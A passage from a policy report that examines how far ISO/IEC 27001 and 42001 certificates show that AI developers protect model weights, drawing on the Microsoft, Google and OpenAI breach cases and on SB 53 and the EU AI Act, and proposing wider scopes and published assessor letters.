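The group used a stolen signing key. When people log in to an online service, an identity system gives their browser or email program a token, a small piece of data that proves who they are. The system signs the token with a secret key, and other services accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone with the key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

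The key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's identity system for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for company and government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the email service accept tokens signed with it. The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed unusual activity in June 2023 and told Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion itself.

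The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021, but it stopped replacing its consumer keys by hand that year after the process contributed to an outage. It had no automatic system to replace the keys or to warn staff about old ones. Microsoft never established how the group had obtained the key.

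Microsoft almost certainly held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate at the time. The certificate Schellman issued to the company on 15 May 2024 gives an original registration date of 29 November 2011. The services it lists include "Microsoft Accounts", the identity system for consumers, and Microsoft Entra ID, the identity system for organizations.

But this certificate dates from almost a year after the theft was discovered, and it refers to a Statement of Applicability from 2024. It does not show when each service was added. It seems more likely than not that the consumer identity system was in scope in 2023, because so much else depends on it, but Microsoft may have added it later. A reader would need the certificate in force in 2023 to settle this.

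If the system was in scope, the old key reflects worse on the audit than the software flaw does. Auditors could hardly have found the flaw without studying how Microsoft's services checked signatures, which they don't normally do. An unreplaced key is a much more ordinary problem, and an auditor could have found it by comparing Microsoft's rule on replacing keys with the date of the last replacement. At least one annual audit should have taken place between the end of manual replacement and the discovery of the theft. The auditors may have sampled other controls, or they may have found the problem and recorded a nonconformity that the public never saw.

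If the system that controls who can log in was out of scope, the audit did not fail, but the certificate could have misled customers who assumed it covered that system.

The theft led to no visible change in the certificate. The May 2024 version keeps the 2011 registration date, so someone who relied on certificates alone would not have learned of the theft.

A signing key is like model weights in that both are secret files a thief can copy without disturbing the original. But Microsoft could make the stolen key useless by no longer accepting it, whereas a developer cannot disable stolen weights.

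The case shows that a long-certified company can go two years neglecting a basic procedure for one of its most important secrets. One case does not show that certified companies are breached as often as uncertified ones, or more often. Nearly all large cloud companies hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, so nearly all their breaches will involve a certificate holder, whether or not certification helps.

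### Google and OpenAI

An insider stole AI secrets from Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, copied confidential files about the hardware and software of its AI data centres to his personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was involved with technology companies in China. According to US prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

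Google was certified throughout. The 2024 scope covered products for business customers, but it is unclear whether that included engineering documents about the machines that run them. The 2022 scope may have been different.

Even a certificate with a clear scope would have been weak evidence that Ding's employer could prevent the theft. Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took. His employer had systems to watch for data leaving its network, and an auditor who checked that they existed and worked as planned could reasonably have been satisfied. Documents are also much easier to smuggle out than weights, since a few hundred pages of text fit in a notes application and a file of several terabytes doesn't. The case is therefore better evidence about the theft of research know-how than about the theft of weights.

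Less is publicly known about OpenAI. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from employees' discussions about its technology. According to the report, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because no customer information had been stolen.

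It is not clear whether OpenAI held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate at the time of the breach, since its description of the current certificate is undated. A scope that names only the API and two versions of ChatGPT would probably exclude an employee discussion forum, unless the auditors treated the forum as a supporting system. The case also shows why a count of known breaches is a poor measure of security, since the public learned of this one from journalists more than a year later.

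### How far a certificate should change a belief

Even without good data on breaches, readers can work out how much a certificate should matter under different assumptions. The answer depends on how much more likely a strongly secured developer is to hold one than a weakly secured developer.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is strongly secured, meaning that a capable state would have serious difficulty stealing its weights. Suppose also that 95 per cent of strongly secured developers and 80 per cent of weakly secured ones hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

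Imagine 1,000 such developers. Of the 300 that are strongly secured, 285 hold a certificate. Of the 700 that are weakly secured, 560 do. The share of certificate holders that are strongly secured is therefore

285 ÷ (285 + 560) ≈ 34 per cent.

Learning that the developer has a certificate should raise the outsider's estimate only from 30 to about 34 per cent, because almost every developer in this example has one. A missing certificate is more informative. It should lower the estimate to about 10 per cent, because only 15 strongly secured developers lack a certificate, compared with 140 weakly secured ones.

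Other assumptions give very different results:

| Question | Estimate before | Certified, if yes | Certified, if no | Estimate with certificate | Estimate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against states? | 30% | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| The same, if few weak developers get certified | 30% | 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |
| The same, with adverse selection | 30% | 70% | 90% | 25% | 56% |
| Does the developer handle basic security competently? | 70% | 90% | 30% | 88% | 25% |

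The audit does not test whether a state could steal the weights. If it did, the second row would be reasonable. The third row would require weak developers to seek certificates more eagerly than strong ones, as happened with the websites Edelman studied. The costs of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit make that less likely, but it could happen if strong developers relied on stricter private assessments instead of getting a certificate.

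The fourth row covers an easier question, the one a certificate is best suited to answer. A developer that had never assigned responsibility for security, or that left former employees' accounts open for years, would have much more trouble passing an audit than one that had underestimated a foreign intelligence service. DSIT's finding about the 53 ISO/IEC 27001 holders is a reason not to put the figure for incompetent developers much below 30 per cent.

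A second certificate should change the estimate less than the first. If an outsider treated an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent evidence with the same 95 and 80 per cent rates, the estimate in the first row would rise again, from 34 to about 38 per cent. Most of that rise would count the same evidence twice, because a company that obtains one certificate is likely to obtain the other with the same compliance staff and perhaps the same auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires less protection against theft.

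## How certificates are used and how they could say more

A certificate is better evidence that a developer handles basic security competently than that the developer could withstand an attack by a state. How much this matters depends on who relies on the certificate and for what.

### Customers, safety frameworks and ratings

Certificates are most useful to customers. Before a company buys an AI service, its security staff usually want to know how the supplier manages things like passwords, backups and staff screening. They can send the supplier a long questionnaire, or accept a certificate in place of many of the answers. Suppliers make this easy. For example, Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27017:2015 Certificate* (2025) is a web page where customers can download the company's cloud security certificate and see its dates.

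A certificate is meant to let a customer read its scope and conclude that the supplier has a working process for protecting the service it covers. But few customers have a reason to ask about model weights.

Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They expect a framework to specify its protections in advance, including security controls against model theft.

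A developer could cite its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in this part of its framework. The certificate would support the claim that the developer runs an organized security programme, but not that the programme is strong enough for a particular model. Auditors judge a company partly against its own objectives, so the certificate could be better evidence of the second claim if those objectives included the framework's security promises. If Birch promised in its framework to protect its weights from insiders and made that promise an objective of its information security management system (ISMS), the auditors would have to consider whether Birch was pursuing it.

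Outside groups rate the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each one on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Yet ISO/IEC 27001 requires a certified company to have criteria for accepting risks to its information. The certified developers among the twelve must therefore have set such criteria privately, though not necessarily for the other dangers that a framework covers.

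The researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A certificate has nearly the opposite limitation, because auditors examine what a company does, but the public cannot read the rules they check it against. A rating and a certificate would complement each other if the auditors tested the same promises the raters read, but outsiders cannot currently tell whether they do.

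### What the law requires

The table below gives the main legal duties that concern weight security and how far an ISO certificate helps a developer meet each one.

| Law or code | Duty | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe how the developer uses standards | Supports | Supports |
| California's SB 53 | Describe how it secures unreleased weights | Supports, if the scope includes them | Adds little |
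| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, broadly as in California | Supports | Supports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo audits, from 2028 | Supports at most | Supports at most |
| EU AI Act | Give the most capable models adequate cybersecurity | Supports | Adds little |
| EU Code of Practice | State which attackers the security should stop | Does not satisfy | Does not satisfy |
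| European Commission's requests of August 2026 | Answer questions about security practices | Supports | Adds little |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, deals most directly with what certificates leave out. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents. Each of these developers must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including national and international standards, third-party assessments, and the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders.

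This duty applies only to unreleased weights, but the scopes that developers publish mostly name products, which normally run on released models. A typical certificate may therefore cover released weights but omit the training systems that hold the unreleased ones. A developer that cited such a certificate in its framework would still need to describe how it protects those systems.

SB 53 could make a developer's voluntary commitment to hold a certificate binding, although it does not require one. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If Birch wrote in its framework that it would maintain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering its training cluster, it could break the law by letting the certificate lapse.

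SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose Birch announced that its certificate showed that its weights were safe from theft, when the certificate's scope covered only its API. A certification body could already object to this as misleading advertising. The state might also object under SB 53 if the claim related to a risk such as strangers using the model to build a biological weapon.

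SB 53 does less to inform the public about actual thefts. The theft of weights by itself counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Developers must normally report such incidents to the state within 15 days, but a developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights might have nothing to report until someone used the model to cause harm. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymized totals.

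New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian approach, so a certificate has much the same role there. The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is different. If a law requires an auditor to decide whether a developer has kept the promises in its safety framework, the auditor could use an ISO audit only as background, because an ISO audit doesn't assess whether those promises were kept.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect each model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for a security goal that identifies the attackers a signatory intends to stop, including outsiders without state support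 and insiders.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate cannot meet this requirement, because it does not identify an attacker. It can still help once the developer has set its goal. For example, if Birch told the regulator that insiders were a threat but ignored them in its ISMS risk assessment, an auditor who noticed would have good reason to question the assessment. A developer could also attach a certificate when it answers the Commission's questions about its security practices, but the Commission would presumably want to know about the practices themselves.

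### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

Article 40 of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards. Authorities assume that such a company meets the legal requirements those standards cover unless there is evidence otherwise. To qualify, a standard must be adopted by a European standards organization at the Commission's request, and the Commission must then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

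ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, before the AI Act became law, and did not write it in response to such a request. It became a European standard in 2026, but this alone does not make it a harmonised one. European standards organizations adopt many international standards that have no special status in EU law.

The distinction is also justified. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organization choose its own objectives and decide which risks to accept. The AI Act sets requirements to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company cannot avoid them by declaring a high tolerance for risk. If conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 created a presumption of conformity with the Act, a company could in effect set part of its own legal standard.

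The certificate also covers an organization's management system, whereas the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to particular systems. Birch could have excellent procedures and still release a system that broke the rules. A company preparing for the Act may nevertheless save work by following ISO/IEC 42001, because it will already have assigned responsibilities, assessed impacts and kept records. The company would be wrong to tell customers that the certificate makes its AI compliant with the Act.

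### A scope that includes the weights

Existing rules allow a developer to get a more informative certificate. A company can choose to certify only some of its functions, and protecting model weights could be one of them. ISO's definition of a certification document also includes supplementary documents, without limiting their number, so a developer could list many training sites in an annex. Google's 2024 certificate similarly has eight pages of products and locations.

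The extra audit fees for a wider scope would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Certifying only Birch's customer service takes 35 auditor days over the first certification and the cycle that follows, while certifying the whole company takes 49. At a hypothetical rate of $3,000 a day, the extra 14 days would cost $42,000.

Bringing the training systems up to the company's own rules, and keeping them there, is a larger burden than the auditors' fees. Researchers who currently copy checkpoints freely might have to request access and wait for approval. Such delays matter to a company that is racing its competitors, and they probably explain narrow scopes better than the fees do.

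### Publishing the Statement of Applicability

Even a scope that named the weights would not tell readers which controls were in place. *SECure* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley, 2020), which proposes a certificate for the social and environmental effects of AI systems, criticizes existing certificates because companies advertise the certification mark widely while the Statement of Applicability is not easily available to the public. This problem also affects security. The paper proposes making the Statement part of the certificate.

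Under ISO/IEC 27001, the scope statement shows which parts of a system the auditors covered, although some value the Statement of Applicability mainly for this. Readers need both documents. A published Statement of Applicability would show, for example, whether Birch had added a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold its model weights, though perhaps not what the limit was.

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27006-1* argues that the current practice of citing the Statement on a certificate discourages companies from updating their controls when they discover new risks. Including the entire Statement in the certificate could make this worse, because Birch might need a new certificate each time it added a control. It would be more practical for Birch to publish the Statement separately, with a version number and date that readers could match to the certificate.

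Birch could also publish a summary and keep the rest private, using SB 53 as a model. That law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers of a Statement redacted this way would at least know that something was missing.

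Gupta and colleagues also want certificates to be short-lived because AI systems change quickly. This would suit a developer that might train several models during a normal three-year cycle. If Birch renewed its certificate every year, the initial audit would take 21 auditor days and each of the three renewals would take 14, for a total of 63 days instead of 49. The researchers want to automate certification so that smaller organizations can afford it. Automated checks could confirm which accounts can read the weights, but they would be much less useful for judging whether a risk assessment is realistic.

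### Adding a set of controls for weights

A developer could adopt a published set of controls for model weights instead of designing its own. Cloud companies already use published controls from ISO/IEC 27017, on cloud security, and ISO/IEC 27018, on personal data in public clouds. According to *ISO/IEC 27017*, an article by the audit firm Linford & Co, the 27017 standard adds guidance to 37 existing controls and introduces seven new ones for the cloud. A company can extend the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to include ISO/IEC 27017, but cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 27017 alone.

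This practice began before the rules clearly provided for it. The SecAware blog post *The formalities of certification* (2019) describes an argument in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security after at least one accredited certification body had issued certificates for these standards. The standards were not written for certification, so auditors had to judge for themselves what was enough.

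An amendment by ISO/IEC (2020) then allowed certificates to name national and international standards as the source of a company's controls. The 2024 edition replaced the amended text, and IAF lists refined rules on referring to other standards among that edition's main changes.

A developer has even more freedom in choosing its controls. According to a note in the 2024 rules, quoted by ISO27001security, a company could be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 even if none of its necessary controls came from Annex A. Birch could therefore take its controls from RAND's list for SL3 or the draft SL5 standard, as long as it still compared them with Annex A and justified any omissions.

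Naming such a source on the certificate might be harder, because the 2020 wording referred to national and international standards, which a think tank's recommendations are not. A standard for weight security from ISO, IEC or a national standards body would be a safer choice, but the most relevant work is still in draft.

The experience with ISO/IEC 27017 also suggests making such a standard's requirements precise and mandatory. If it said that a developer "should limit" who can copy the weights, auditors would again have to decide for themselves what was enough. If it said that no more than 20 people "shall" be able to copy them, as RAND recommends for SL3, two auditors would probably reach the same conclusion. But such a precise requirement would go out of date sooner.

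### A specimen scope statement

Birch could put the following scope statement on a certificate. The details are invented, and Birch would have to fill in the names in square brackets.

> This certificate covers the information security management system that protects the weights of every model Birch has trained, or is training, with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not Birch has released the model. "Weights" includes checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed copies. The system covers training, storage, transfer, research, evaluation, service to customers and deletion. It includes all staff, contractors and suppliers who can reach the weights or administer the machines that hold them. The sites are the training data centres in [cities], the storage site in [city], the serving sites in Annex 1, and every office from which staff can reach the weights. The certificate does not cover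 copies that [cloud company] holds on machines under [cloud company]'s control. The controls are listed in the Statement of Applicability, version 4.0, dated 3 August 2026, and include those in [weight security standard].

Most of this wording prevents a specific misunderstanding. Without the definition of weights, Birch could leave its checkpoints in a poorly protected research account and still claim that the finished model was in scope. The reference to people who administer the machines brings the management network into scope. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from SB 53, so a reader could compare the certificate with Birch's legal duties, although a model below it could also be dangerous.

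The exclusion is as useful as the rest of the scope statement, because a reader who knows that the cloud company's copies are out of scope can ask for that company's certificate. With current scope statements, readers often have to infer exclusions from what is missing.

Even this statement would not show how secure the weights were. Alder, which accepted the risk of theft by a state, could use it word for word. It omits which attackers Birch planned for, whether anyone tried to steal the weights, and what the auditors found wrong.

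### A confidential audit with a public letter

Birch could supply this information by commissioning a confidential security assessment and publishing a short letter from the assessor. Accountants already offer something similar. A SOC 2 report on a company's controls normally goes only to customers and others who agree to keep it private, while a SOC 3 report is a shorter public version.

| Subject | What the public letter could include | What would stay confidential |
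|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | "Birch intends these controls to stop a state-backed team of 100 people working for a year with $10 million." | Intelligence about particular groups |
| Tests performed | "Twelve testers spent 40 days trying to copy the weights, starting with an ordinary engineer's access." | The routes and tools they tried |
| Result | "They did not obtain a complete copy." | How far they got, and what stopped them |
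| Exceptions found | "We found two serious weaknesses. Birch has corrected both, and we have checked the corrections." | What the weaknesses were |
| Limits | "We did not test the cloud company's machines." | Network diagrams |

The figures would help readers judge the result. Twelve testers working for 40 days put in 480 person-days, which is more than half of the 800 assumed earlier for a criminal gang but only 2 per cent of the 24,000 assumed for the state-backed team named in the letter. The test would be decent evidence of security against the gang and weak evidence of security against the state-backed team, even though Birch had planned for both. However, testers who start with an engineer's access save the time a real attacker would need to get it.

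The certification body may be the wrong firm to write the letter. Under the final draft of the 2024 audit rules (ISO/IEC, 2023), a certification body cannot carry out internal security reviews of a client's ISMS. If it tested Birch's defences and then relied on that test in the certification audit, it would risk breaking this rule. Birch could instead hire a separate security firm to do the testing, and give the test report to its ISO auditors. The firm would need Birch's permission to publish anything, so the contract should settle this before the work begins.

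If Birch could read the letter before deciding whether to release it, it would be tempted to publish only good results, and readers would have to guess whether a missing letter meant a failed test. It would be better for Birch to promise in its safety framework to publish the letter every year, whatever the result, allowing a delay while it fixes serious weaknesses. SB 53 would then require Birch to keep the promise for as long as it remained in the framework. Birch could withdraw the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

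### The costs of saying more

Publishing more detail could help attackers. A list of 130 data centre cities may be harmless, but a certificate identifying the one site that stores every checkpoint would show a foreign intelligence service where to recruit staff or rent a nearby office. Birch could replace the city with a code and have the auditors confirm that the coded list was complete. Outsiders would not learn the location, which few of them need, but would still know that the storage site was in scope.

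Information about which type of attacker a developer planned for is also somewhat sensitive. If Alder announced that it had planned only for criminals, a state would know that Alder was an easier target than Birch. But a capable state could probably learn this anyway by probing Alder's network or asking its former employees, whereas customers and regulators have no such means. The announcement would also embarrass Alder into spending more on security, which is part of the reason for requiring it.

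A shortage of competent auditors is harder to solve. The final draft lets an audit team share technical knowledge, so one specialist in AI infrastructure could be enough for a team. The certification body also decides which technical areas need special competence. A scope that named a training cluster would expose any lack of expertise, because the auditors would have to examine accelerators and checkpoint systems instead of ordinary office servers. People who understand these systems well mostly work for developers, chip makers or governments, and a security firm that hired them from Birch would have to keep them off Birch's audit.

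Fuller certificates would also give developers new ways to define the task narrowly. A developer could count only complete copies as weights, although part of the file may be enough for a thief. It could let testers attack from the internet but without an employee's login, or plan only for a single hacker with $10,000. An expert could point out each choice, since it would be visible in the scope or the letter, but a hurried customer might see only the words "weight security" and be more confident than before.

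Competition makes this worse. If Birch brings its training cluster into scope, its auditors will have more places to find nonconformities, and a serious one could get its certificate suspended. Alder, with a scope limited to its API, would avoid that risk and could still tell customers that it was certified under ISO/IEC 27001. Birch would benefit commercially from its extra work only if customers could see the difference and cared about it.

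Developers are therefore unlikely to widen their scopes much unless somebody with influence over them asks. A government that buys AI services could require suppliers to use a scope like the specimen above and to publish an assessor's letter. It has more reason to do so than most customers, because it would have to deal with the consequences if somebody used a stolen model to attack the public.
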